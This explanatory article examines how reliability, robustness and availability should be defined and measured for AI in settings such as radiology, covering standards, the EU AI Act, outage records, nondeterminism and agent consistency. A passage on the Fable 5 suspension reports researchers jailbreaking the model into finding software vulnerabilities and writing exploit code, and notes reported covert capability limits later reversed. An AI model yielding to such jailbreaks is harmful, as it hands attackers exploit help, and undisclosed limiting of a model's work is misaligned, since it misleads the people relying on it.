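# What "robust and reliable" should mean for AI in high-stakes settings

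## How robustness and reliability are defined

People want machines to be reliable and robust when mistakes could cause injury or other serious damage. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when inputs or surroundings change. Both terms come from older branches of engineering and now appear in laws, purchasing contracts and technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI), including systems that read medical scans or drive cars.

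Most such systems are built around a model, a program that learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. No one can list in advance every input that a model will get wrong, so developers usually report its average accuracy, the share of test cases it got right. That average leaves out much of what a hospital or a regulator needs to know.

Suppose two systems check chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and each gives the right answer on 950 of 1,000 test images. The first system is wrong on every image from a patient with a metal implant in the chest and right on all the others. The second system's 50 errors follow no pattern that anyone can find. A hospital using the first system can send implant patients to a radiologist and use the software for everyone else. With the second system, any answer has a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, so a person would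 have to check every answer to catch the errors. But the first system's accuracy would fall to 60% on a heart ward where 40% of patients have implants, and if nobody had noticed the pattern, those patients would bear every mistake.

### Faults, errors and failures

Computer engineers have a settled vocabulary for analyzing such cases, much of it from a taxonomy of dependable computing that Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr published in 2004. A fault is the underlying cause, such as a broken sensor, a programming mistake or a gap in the training data. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure happens when the service the user receives departs from correct service. In the first X-ray system, the fault might be a lack of implant patients in the training data, the error a score that is far too low, and the failure a report of "no collapsed lung" on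 a doctor's screen. Sending implant patients to a radiologist prevents the failure without removing the fault.

The same taxonomy separates availability, which is readiness for correct service, from reliability, which is continuity of correct service. A system can have high availability and low reliability. A server that drops out for one second in every hour is available more than 99.9% of the time, but it never runs for two hours without a failure. A server that runs for eleven months and is then down for one is much less available, though it runs far longer without a failure. Availability can be measured as a share of time or a share of requests, but under either measure an immediate wrong answer does not count as correct service.

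When an AI system fails, it can be hard to say which part failed. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model (AI that generates text) presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and does the wrong thing. No single component appears to have failed. Someone therefore has to define correct service for the whole system, including the technician, before anyone can count its failures.

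### The same words in different official texts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability, accuracy and robustness in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST took the definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued in 2022. A reliable item can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values, or to values accepted as true. A robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances".

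Under the first of these definitions, a system's reliability depends on the time interval and the stated conditions. If each of the two X-ray systems reads 40 images a day, and implant patients make up 5% of arrivals and come in at random, either system has about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of getting through a day without a wrong answer. If the stated conditions include only patients without implants, the first system's chance of a faultless day rises as close to 100% as its test results can support, while the second system's hardly changes. A reliability figure with its conditions written out therefore shows a difference between the systems that average accuracy does not.

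A supplier could make almost any reliability claim true by making the conditions narrow enough. A demand for robustness broadens those conditions, because NIST pairs robustness with generalizability and extends it to uses that nobody anticipated at the start. NIST also asks that a system minimise harm to people in unexpected settings, so the demand covers the consequences of failure as well as performance. It warns that accuracy and robustness can be in tension, so a buyer who presses for the highest score on one test set may give up some performance elsewhere.

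NIST puts availability in another part of its scheme, under security, alongside confidentiality and integrity. It describes availability as something that systems maintain by preventing unauthorised access. An outage caused by a botched update or an overloaded server, with no attacker involved, has no obvious place in that scheme, even though it can delay a patient's scan result just as an attack can.

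ISO/IEC 25059, the ISO and IEC quality model for AI systems, differs again by making robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability, according to a summary in the draft of another standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025). That draft covers statistical tests for neural networks (the layered mathematical functions behind most current AI). Its definition of robustness is stricter than the earlier one NIST adopted, because it refers to performance under "any circumstances" rather than "a variety of circumstances". No system could meet that definition literally, and the draft then divides the goal into two parts.

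In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions inside the intended area of use. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, the draft's examples are background voices, a poor microphone and technical words borrowed from English. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns conditions outside that area, such as speakers of Austrian German. It also covers changes in proportions. If a developer measured performance on equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the actual speakers are men, the overall result may differ even though every voice is of a familiar kind. The X-ray system on the heart ward had this problem. The draft may still change before it becomes a standard, but the distinction is useful because it requires a supplier to state which change the system can withstand. The word "robust" means little without that detail, since reviewers have found it used for eight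 separate concepts in medicine alone.

NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a note now at the top of the framework. These deletions would not affect the definitions of reliability and robustness. In August 2026 the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the revision as in progress, so the 2023 wording stands for now.

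### What European law requires and leaves open

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must address feedback loops, in which biased outputs return as inputs. The article does not use the words "reliability" or "availability".

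The article sets no number or test for "appropriate" or "as resilient as possible", because one threshold could hardly suit both a tumour detector and a program that sorts job applications. Providers must declare their accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, but the article contains no matching duty for robustness. A hospital could therefore receive a precise accuracy figure with only general assurances about old scanners or unfamiliar patients, and the supplier might still have fully met its duty to declare. The article leaves it to the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

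One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its binding articles, is more concrete. *Recital 75*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies appear or when it is working outside predetermined boundaries. This requires someone to set the boundaries in advance and give the system a way to detect that it has crossed them. The interruption must also be safe where the system is used, as it is for a program that sorts X-rays but may not be for one that controls a ventilator.

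Technical standards are supposed to fill the gaps. If a provider follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authorities then have the burden of proving otherwise. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting the standards, and the Commission's request to them lists accuracy and robustness as separate items.

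Many people still associate the draft prEN 18229-2 with Article 15, but the draft's status has become confusing. An earlier project entry for the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards institute, gave the scope of this second part as accuracy and robustness. A later DIN entry keeps that title but has an abstract about transparency and a draft edition dated January 2027. StandICT.eu, an initiative that supports European standards experts, lists the same number under the title "Transparency" on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page. DIN also lists a separate Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. Most likely, robustness has moved to Part 5 and prEN 18229-2 is no longer the document to wait for.

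That would leave the robustness standard well behind related standards. Part 3, on human oversight, had already reached a public enquiry, which DIN scheduled to close on 7 October 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the whole programme, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Even so, the Commission reviews each finished standard before citing it, so a robustness standard looks very unlikely to have legal effect before 2027.

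The duties have also been postponed. Under the original timetable, as described by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, they were to begin in August 2026, with a transition of two years for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and three years for products under Annex I. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Medical devices come under Annex I, which had the longer transition originally, so their date is presumably August 2028, though a manufacturer would want to confirm this in the amended text. Until then, a buyer who wants a definite level of robustness will mostly have to write it into the contract.

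### From a percentage to a testable claim

Pan and colleagues propose a "reliability triangle" for such a contract, in which a claim means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs and conditions for which the supplier makes the claim. In this perspective paper, they argue from engineering practice, not from an experiment. Without a definition of failure, supplier and buyer can count different events. Without an envelope, the supplier can explain away every bad result as misuse. Without evidence, the buyer has only the supplier's word that the system performs as claimed.

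They also apply the scheme to data on self-driving cars. California requires companies that test such cars to report disengagements, so the failure here is an exit from autonomous mode, not a crash. The envelope is testing on public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The evidence is 479 events at four companies, together with the miles each company drove. Ranking the companies by events alone gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile, because a company that drives more tends to record more events. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but once they allowed for the uneven scatter of the monthly counts, they could no longer distinguish the fall from zero. Even a clear improvement would have given a regulator little information about injuries, because the failure being counted is a disengagement.

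Now take the sentence "the system is 95% accurate" and apply it to collapsed lungs. If 50 of 1,000 patients have one, a program that clears everybody is right 950 times and finds nobody. The claim therefore needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. The program that clears everybody has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. A version that someone could test might run as follows:

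> Version 3.2 of the software returns an answer within five minutes, flags at least 90% of the collapsed lungs that a panel of three radiologists confirms, and clears at least 95% of the patients without a collapsed lung. This claim covers frontal chest X-rays of adults without chest implants, taken on the hospital's two named machines. It is based on a test of 4,000 consecutive patients, 200 of them with a collapsed lung, at hospitals that supplied no training data. It no longer applies once the supplier changes the model or the hospital replaces a machine.

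This invented example is written so that every clause could turn out to be false. The five-minute limit means a late answer counts as a failure, so the claim also covers part of availability. The number of patients matters too. If the software flagged 190 of the 200 collapsed lungs, the observed sensitivity would be 95%, but the true figure could plausibly lie between about 91% and 97%. That range supports "at least 90%" but not "at least 95%". Claims about much rarer failures need far more evidence, and some industries set numerical targets for such failures.

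The final sentence of the example follows from Pan and colleagues' point that evidence can go out of date. When a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes, they want the owner to document the change and retest whatever it affects, because results from the old configuration may no longer hold. An engineer can often trace which parts of a mechanical device a new component touches, but the effects of a change are harder to trace in a neural network. Retraining on one type of image can alter the answers on another, so a cautious owner may have to repeat most of the test. That is expensive for a supplier that updates its model every month, so it makes sense to settle in advance which changes void the claim.

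They also want the definition of failure to include unauthorised actions, breaches of privacy and correct conclusions that rest on invalid reasoning, as well as wrong answers. Counting invalid reasoning as failure is contestable for a system that only labels images, since nobody reads its inner workings anyway, but more persuasive for one that writes out a plan and then acts on it. To compare failures of different weight, they approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. This formula can assign the same risk to a minor slip in every hundred cases and a disaster in every million, though a hospital would not treat them alike.

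### Terms for mistakes, confidence and fallback

Besides the three corners of the triangle, several other terms describe how a system behaves on repeated, altered or difficult cases. Pan and colleagues sort the measurements into six dimensions. Four of them (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) are also the four parts of a decomposition from Princeton. The other two, recoverability and governability, are for systems that act on the world or keep a memory.

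Consistency here means giving the same result when someone runs the same case again under the same conditions. A consistent system can still be wrong, since it can repeat the same mistake. Some writers also call a system consistent if its answers stay the same when its inputs change slightly, which the ISO/IEC draft calls "stability". Article 15 uses "consistently" in a third sense, to mean that a system's quality holds over its lifecycle. A supplier who promises consistency should say which of these it has measured.

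Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. A new scanner or a new mix of patients can cause it. When the data shift, a system may show graceful degradation, meaning that its performance declines gradually and visibly, or it may collapse. A silent failure is a wrong output that gives no sign of being wrong. A failure is predictable if the system, its users or its monitors can anticipate when it will occur and what form it will take. Predictability depends partly on what people know about the system. The first X-ray system fails silently on implant patients until somebody discovers the pattern, after which its failures are predictable even though the software has not changed.

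Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and the score's usefulness depends on its calibration and discrimination. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. A score discriminates well if it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A system can have one property without the other. If the second X-ray system reported 95% confidence on every image, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the score would not help find the 50 mistakes. If it instead reported 60% on every correct answer and 50% on every wrong one, the score would separate them completely but badly understate how often the system is right.

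A score that discriminates well lets a system abstain, which means declining to answer and passing the case to a person or another method. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. Pan and colleagues consider a system to have behaved reliably if it detects an incomplete or unsupported chain of reasoning and hands the case over. This is sensible, but on its own it would reward a system that never answers, so an accuracy figure for a system that can abstain should be reported with its coverage. If the first X-ray system abstained on implant patients, it would have 95% coverage on the original test and no wrong answers among the rest. On the heart ward, the same rule would give 60% coverage, and the radiologists would have to read the other 40% of the images themselves.

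Engineers distinguish two designs for handling complete failure. A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state, as a railway signal does when it turns red. A fail-operational system keeps providing an essential service, perhaps at a reduced level, because stopping would itself cause harm. The interruption that Recital 75 describes is fail-safe.

Either design may rely on a backup, but backups are vulnerable to common-cause failure, where several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. If two readers independently miss 5% of collapsed lungs each, both will miss the same one only 0.25% of the time. If both are models trained on the same images, none of which showed implants, they may miss the same patients, which would keep the joint rate near 5%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, and they advise against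 multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently.

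## Whether the system is available when needed

A supplier's promise of 90% sensitivity is worth nothing to a patient who arrives while the software is down. Engineers work out the share of time a system runs from two averages. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average running time from one repair to the next failure, and the mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time from a failure to the return of service. Over a long period with *n* failures, the system runs for *n* × MTBF hours and is down for *n* × MTTR hours. Availability is the running time divided by the total, so *n* cancels out:

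> availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

A service that runs for an average of 999 hours between failures and takes one hour to restore is available 99.9% of the time, and so is one that runs for 9,990 hours and takes ten to restore. Halving the repair time raises availability as much as doubling the time between failures, and it may be easier, because much of the repair time is spent on diagnosis. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, reconstruct a ChatGPT outage of 10 April 2024. Users began reporting trouble at about 17:30. OpenAI's engineers started investigating at 17:56, found the cause at 20:39, and had a fix in place ten minutes later.

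### Downtime in hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so 99% availability allows 87.6 hours of downtime a year, 99.9% allows 8.76 hours, and 99.99% allows about 53 minutes.

An AI reading usually depends on several services, and the failure of any one of them stops it. Suppose a hospital needs its image archive, its internet connection and the supplier's cloud service, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently. All three work at once about 99.7% of the time (0.999³), which leaves about 26 hours of downtime a year. The hospital can therefore lose three times as many hours as the contract seems to allow, even if the supplier meets its 99.9% target.

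A yearly average also gives an hour on Sunday night the same weight as an hour on Monday morning. If a clinic is open for 2,000 hours a year and all 26 hours of downtime fall within them, the system's availability during opening hours is 98.7%. Chu and colleagues found that incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were more common on weekdays and peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Heavy use is one likely reason. In Berlin those hours run from 17:00 to 1:00, when a hospital has fewer radiologists to take over if the system fails.

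### Running without giving correct service

Monitoring software can easily check whether a server responds, but it can't check whether an answer such as "no collapsed lung" is true. A conventional program that breaks often produces an error message or nothing at all. A model given an image it cannot handle will usually still give a well-formed answer, and the uptime record will show a success. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by putting wrong predictions in the same class of component failure as slow responses and infrastructure faults.

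A buyer can better estimate what patients experience by calculating effective availability, the share of patients who get any answer. For example, a screening service might be up 99.5% of the time but accept only 85% of scans and reject the rest as too poor to read, as a retinal screening system in Thai clinics did with many of its images. Its effective availability is 0.995 × 0.85, or about 85%. Out of 1,000 patients, about 5 arrive during an outage and 149 have their scans rejected. If 95% of the remaining answers are right, 42 patients get a wrong answer and just over 800 get a correct one.

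The calculation also helps a buyer decide what to pay for. Raising uptime from 99.5% to 99.99% would provide answers for about four more patients in every thousand, while raising acceptance from 85% to 90% would provide them for about fifty more. But the supplier could raise acceptance by relaxing its check on image quality, which might turn rejections into wrong answers, so the buyer needs to see the acceptance rate and the error rate together.

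A late answer can be as useless as no answer, especially when a doctor has to act within minutes. Averages are misleading here too. If 95 of 100 answers arrive in ten seconds and the other five take an hour, the average is just over three minutes. The system would meet a requirement to average under five minutes even though five patients waited an hour, so the contract should state what share of answers must arrive within the time limit.

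A service can also recover for some uses before others. During an outage on 13 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that errors on its main services had returned to normal levels, but that scheduled tasks could still run more than two hours late and some had not run at all. A hospital that had queued its overnight scans as scheduled tasks could still have been waiting for results after the main services recovered.

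### What the outage records contain

Chu and colleagues collected the outage histories and incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published through August 2024. The data covered eight services. For most of them, the median time to resolve an incident was about an hour. Over 90% of each company's incidents ended within ten hours, but between 6% and 8% lasted more than a day. The average time between incidents ranged from about 4 days for ChatGPT to 40 days for a less used OpenAI tool.

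Their figures for ChatGPT give very different availabilities depending on what counts as a failure. ChatGPT had an incident every 4.01 days on average, and incidents took a mean of 3.64 hours to resolve. Since they measured from the start of one incident to the start of the next, these figures imply that ChatGPT was free of incidents about 96% of the time. Its availability calculated from OpenAI's outage record was 99.66%. Much of the difference comes from incidents too minor to count as outages, and from the time engineers spent checking a fix before they closed the report. OpenAI also counts a partial outage at 30% of its length because it affects only some users, though a hospital among those users would be affected for the full length. Counting partial outages in full lowers the figure to about 99.4%.

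The companies' own records for 2026 vary a good deal. OpenAI (2026) published figures for December 2025 to March 2026, and Anthropic (2026) for the 90 days to 10 June. Anthropic (2026) also provides figures for late August, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reported OpenAI's numbers in early September. The "Hours down" column below converts each percentage into hours over 90 days.

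| Period ending | Service | Uptime | Hours down | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | ChatGPT | 99.91% | 1.9 | OpenAI |
| March 2026 | OpenAI's programming interfaces | 99.99% | 0.2 | OpenAI |
| 10 June 2026 | claude.ai | 98.82% | 25.5 | Anthropic |
| 10 June 2026 | Claude programming interface | 99.17% | 17.9 | Anthropic |
| 26 August 2026 | claude.ai | 99.36% | 13.8 | Anthropic |
| 26 August 2026 | Claude programming interface | 99.46% | 11.7 | Anthropic |
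| 4 September 2026 | ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 | Notebookcheck |
| 4 September 2026 | OpenAI's programming interfaces | 99.94% | 1.3 | Notebookcheck |

These are self-reported averages, and OpenAI warns that a customer's availability may vary with the subscription, model and features they use. The companies also decide how serious their own incidents were. OpenAI's *User may experience errors in ChatGPT* (2026) describes five hours of "degraded performance" on 5 March. If that day fell within the first window in the table, OpenAI cannot have counted all five hours as full downtime, because ChatGPT's total downtime in that window was under two hours.

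Outside counts can instead make things look worse than they were. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports an analysis by Ookla, a company that collects complaints from users. Ookla counted the days when a service received more than ten times its median number of complaints. Across four AI apps, there were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them for Claude. If Ookla used one median for the whole period, user growth would explain some of that rise.

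Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), an independent tracker, shows that OpenAI had at least one open incident for 30% of the hours in October 2026, but its list includes faults in advertising accounts and customer support. An incident that a supplier calls "minor" can still leave one customer with no service. In November some American business credit cards stopped working with OpenAI, and the company warned that requests could fail once an affected customer's prepaid balance ran out.

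### Shared causes

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services. By contrast, only about 6% of the public reports that Chu and colleagues collected included a later explanation of what had gone wrong.

Services from one company often fail together. In the data, nearly 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, while about 8% of OpenAI's affected all four. Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between companies and suggested that customers could use one as a backup for another. Their own counts should make a buyer less sure of that, because ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude did, or 24%, compared with 11% of days overall.

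The overlap is larger than expected from chance alone, but seven days are too few to prove a link, and both services fail more on weekdays.

Outages in 2026 give more reason for caution about using one AI provider as a backup for another. On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, all had outages within a few hours. Many reports blamed a Microsoft data centre, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Microsoft's incident history, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a cause. The cause was clearer in November, when Anthropic's link to Microsoft 365, the office software, failed for about a day and Anthropic attributed this to a fault at Microsoft. Pingoru recorded OpenAI's link to the same software failing at the same time. A hospital that paid for both services so that each could back up the other would have lost access to its mail and calendars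 through either one.

### Losing a model by decision

The formula for availability covers breakdowns and repairs, but a working model can also become unavailable because someone decides to withdraw it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days (19 according to McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026).

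The government cited national security. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details, but that it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that less capable models could do the same. This is Anthropic's account, but a customer would have lost access to the model whichever side was right.

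Anthropic's uptime figures leave out the suspension, which lasted 18 days, or 432 hours. The late August figure for claude.ai implies about 14 hours of downtime over 90 days. The website was running during the suspension, with other models available, but a customer who depended on Fable 5 alone would have had it for only about 60 of the 78 days between its release and 26 August, or 77%.

The service also changed when it returned. Anthropic added a stricter filter for cybersecurity requests, which flagged more harmless coding requests than before. When the filter blocked a request, Anthropic notified the user and then sent the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Few medical questions would trigger such a filter, but if a medical product used the same arrangement, some answers would come from a model the hospital might never have tested.

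Unannounced changes are harder to manage. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company reversed hidden limits on the model after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". An uptime monitor would not detect such a change, so a hospital needs a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of any change. The hospital can also run a set of cases with known answers every day and check whether the system's answers differ.

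The retirement of an old version is more predictable, but the hospital needs enough notice to test a replacement. A hospital that X-rays 40 chests a day needs 100 days to collect the 4,000 consecutive patients in the earlier example, so three months' notice would be too short. If it has kept the images and confirmed diagnoses from its first test, it can use them to test the new version in days, though it would still want some recent cases. Running the software on its own computers would protect it from a sudden withdrawal of the online service, but it would have to maintain those computers itself.

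### Service-level objectives and error budgets

Site reliability engineering, which began at Google, offers a way to manage failures while accepting that they cannot be eliminated. A service-level objective is a target for the share of requests that a service handles properly over a set period. The error budget is the share left over. Suppose a supplier processes a million images a month and aims to answer 99.9% of them within five minutes. Its error budget is 1,000 late or missing answers. If a faulty update causes 700 of these in one morning, 300 remain, and the engineers might postpone risky updates until the next month. If they have used very little of the budget, they can release changes faster.

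This works well for the supplier, but the budget covers all its customers together. A hospital that sends 1,200 images a month could lose 1,000 of them while the supplier still met its objective. The hospital therefore needs a target measured on its own requests, and probably a limit on how long any single outage can last.

The budget works badly for wrong answers. If 5% of the supplier's answers are wrong, it makes about 50,000 errors a month, fifty times the budget. The supplier could set a looser budget for errors, but it would still have to know when one had occurred. A missing answer shows up within minutes, whereas a missed collapsed lung may go unnoticed until a radiologist reads the image or the patient gets worse. A budget also counts a false alarm and a missed emergency as one failure each, and no hospital would accept more missed emergencies in exchange for faster updates just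 because the supplier was still within its budget.

Postponing updates may not help either, because errors can rise without any change to the supplier's software. If the cause is a new scanner at the hospital, an update may be the fix. It makes more sense to use the error budget only for outages and delays, and to set separate limits for missed disease and false alarms. Radiologists can check for these errors by rereading a random sample of images, though the sample gives only a rough warning. At a 5% error rate, 400 rereadings would find about 20 errors, but chance could produce anything from 12 to 28, so a rise to 6% could easily go unnoticed.

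### Working without the system

A clinic needs a written procedure for working without the AI system, with a clear trigger for starting it. A good rule would be that if the system doesn't answer within five minutes, a named person declares downtime and sends new images straight to a radiologist. This would be better than waiting for the supplier to announce an outage. Users noticed the ChatGPT failure of April 2024 almost half an hour before the official investigation began, and on 14 August 2026 Anthropic's status page was itself unreachable for some users for about three hours.

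A hospital's procedure for an outage should depend on how long the outage lasts. For an hour, the hospital may be able to hold routine scans and have a radiologist read only the urgent ones. After a day it needs extra radiologists, and for an absence like Fable 5's it needs a different product or a lasting change to the rota. If the hospital has already cut its radiologists' hours because the software saves them work, it may have no extra radiologists to call in.

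Staff also have to remain able to do the work without the system. At 99.9% availability, it would be down for less than nine hours a year, and many staff would never be on duty during an outage. The more dependable the system is, the more the hospital needs planned drills in which staff read images without it. A control room, such as one for a power grid, is less able to wait for the system to come back, because the grid keeps running while the software is down. Its operators need current instrument readings that don't pass through the AI system, and enough practice to act on them.

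Before reconnecting the software, staff should also check which version has returned and test it on some cases with known answers. They should process the backlog by urgency and make sure that a late automated result does not overwrite a radiologist's finding or send a second alert about a patient already treated.

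## Whether the same case gets the same answer

A hospital that runs a few known cases every day to catch unannounced changes may get a different answer even when the supplier has changed nothing. Many checks on AI systems assume that the same input always produces the same output, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that this is often false for language models, even with their randomness switched off. The hospital needs to know how often answers change by themselves before it can conclude anything from a changed answer.

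### Why a fixed model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If "collapsed" has a probability of 70% and "normal" has 30%, about three runs in ten will produce "normal". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, which removes the deliberate randomness.

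Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the effects of rounding. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010, so the total depends on the order of addition. Real models keep more digits, but they also add far more numbers.

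Such small differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once one token differs, the model generates the rest of its answer from different text.

The order of addition changes mainly because of other users, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software uses an order of addition that suits the batch's size. That size depends on how many people are using the service, so the answer about one patient can depend on how busy the server is. Engineers often blame the many parts of a graphics chip for finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but when the lab multiplied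 the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip, it got exactly the same result every time.

The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a check that compares answers word for word would raise false alarms. When the lab switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

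Sometimes the differences affect whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of competition maths problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model, which writes out long workings before it answers, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations. On a larger set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones removed the variation on the competition problems and nearly all of it on the larger set.

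A program that only scores an X-ray for a collapsed lung is much less likely to give different results for the same image than one that writes a report on it. The scoring program usually does no sampling and compares one score with a threshold, so rounding can change the result only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold. The report-writing program picks hundreds of tokens, and two runs could diverge at any of them.

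### What full determinism costs

Batch-invariant routines are slower because they don't always use the fastest order of addition for each batch. When Thinking Machines Lab tested a small model, processing 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Total output fell by 56% because the slower routines applied to the whole batch.

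Newer designs may add much less computing time. *CoRun* (2026) reports that padding batches to controlled shapes, instead of rewriting every routine, produces 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay, though the paper is evaluating its own system. For a hospital that sends a few dozen images a day, even doubling the computing time would probably cost little compared with a radiologist's time.

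A "deterministic" label needs checking. *Vosti* (2026) defines an inference system as deterministic if a fixed model, configuration, prompt and sampling state always produce the same numbers inside the model, down to the last bit. Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, offer modes meant to achieve this. Both produced mismatches when the tests also varied how the server split up a prompt or reused earlier work.

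Determinism is most useful after something has gone wrong, because an investigator can reproduce exactly what the doctor saw. It also makes the daily check with known cases easy to read. But it doesn't make a doubtful answer more certain. If "collapsed" and "normal" are nearly tied, a deterministic system reports the same one every time for the same image, but a slightly different image could still change the answer.

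A buyer who accepts some variation can easily measure it by running many cases twice each. If each answer has a 1% chance of differing from the usual one, running 1,000 cases twice would produce about 20 disagreements, while running one case five times would show a difference only about 5% of the time.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Repeated runs matter most for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as web browsers and databases. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five and denies it in the other two. Two customers with identical claims could get opposite decisions. Their study, by a group at Princeton University, scores this kind of variation with a measure called outcome consistency. If *p* is the share of runs in which the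 agent completes a task correctly, the task's score is

> outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task the agent always gets right, or always gets wrong, scores 1, and an even split scores 0. The refund request scores 0.04.

Two agents that are both right 60% of the time can differ in consistency. A steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

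| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| Right at least once in five runs (pass@5) | 60% | 99% |
| Right in all five runs (pass^5) | 60% | 8% |

The measures in the last two rows have confusingly similar names. For a task with success chance *p*, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do, *p*^*k*. Developers average either one over the tasks in a test. Pass@k makes sense when somebody can recognise a good attempt and discard the others, as a programmer can by running tests on code. Pass^k is the relevant figure when every attempt reaches a customer or a patient. A supplier who advertised pass@5 would make the erratic agent look almost perfect.

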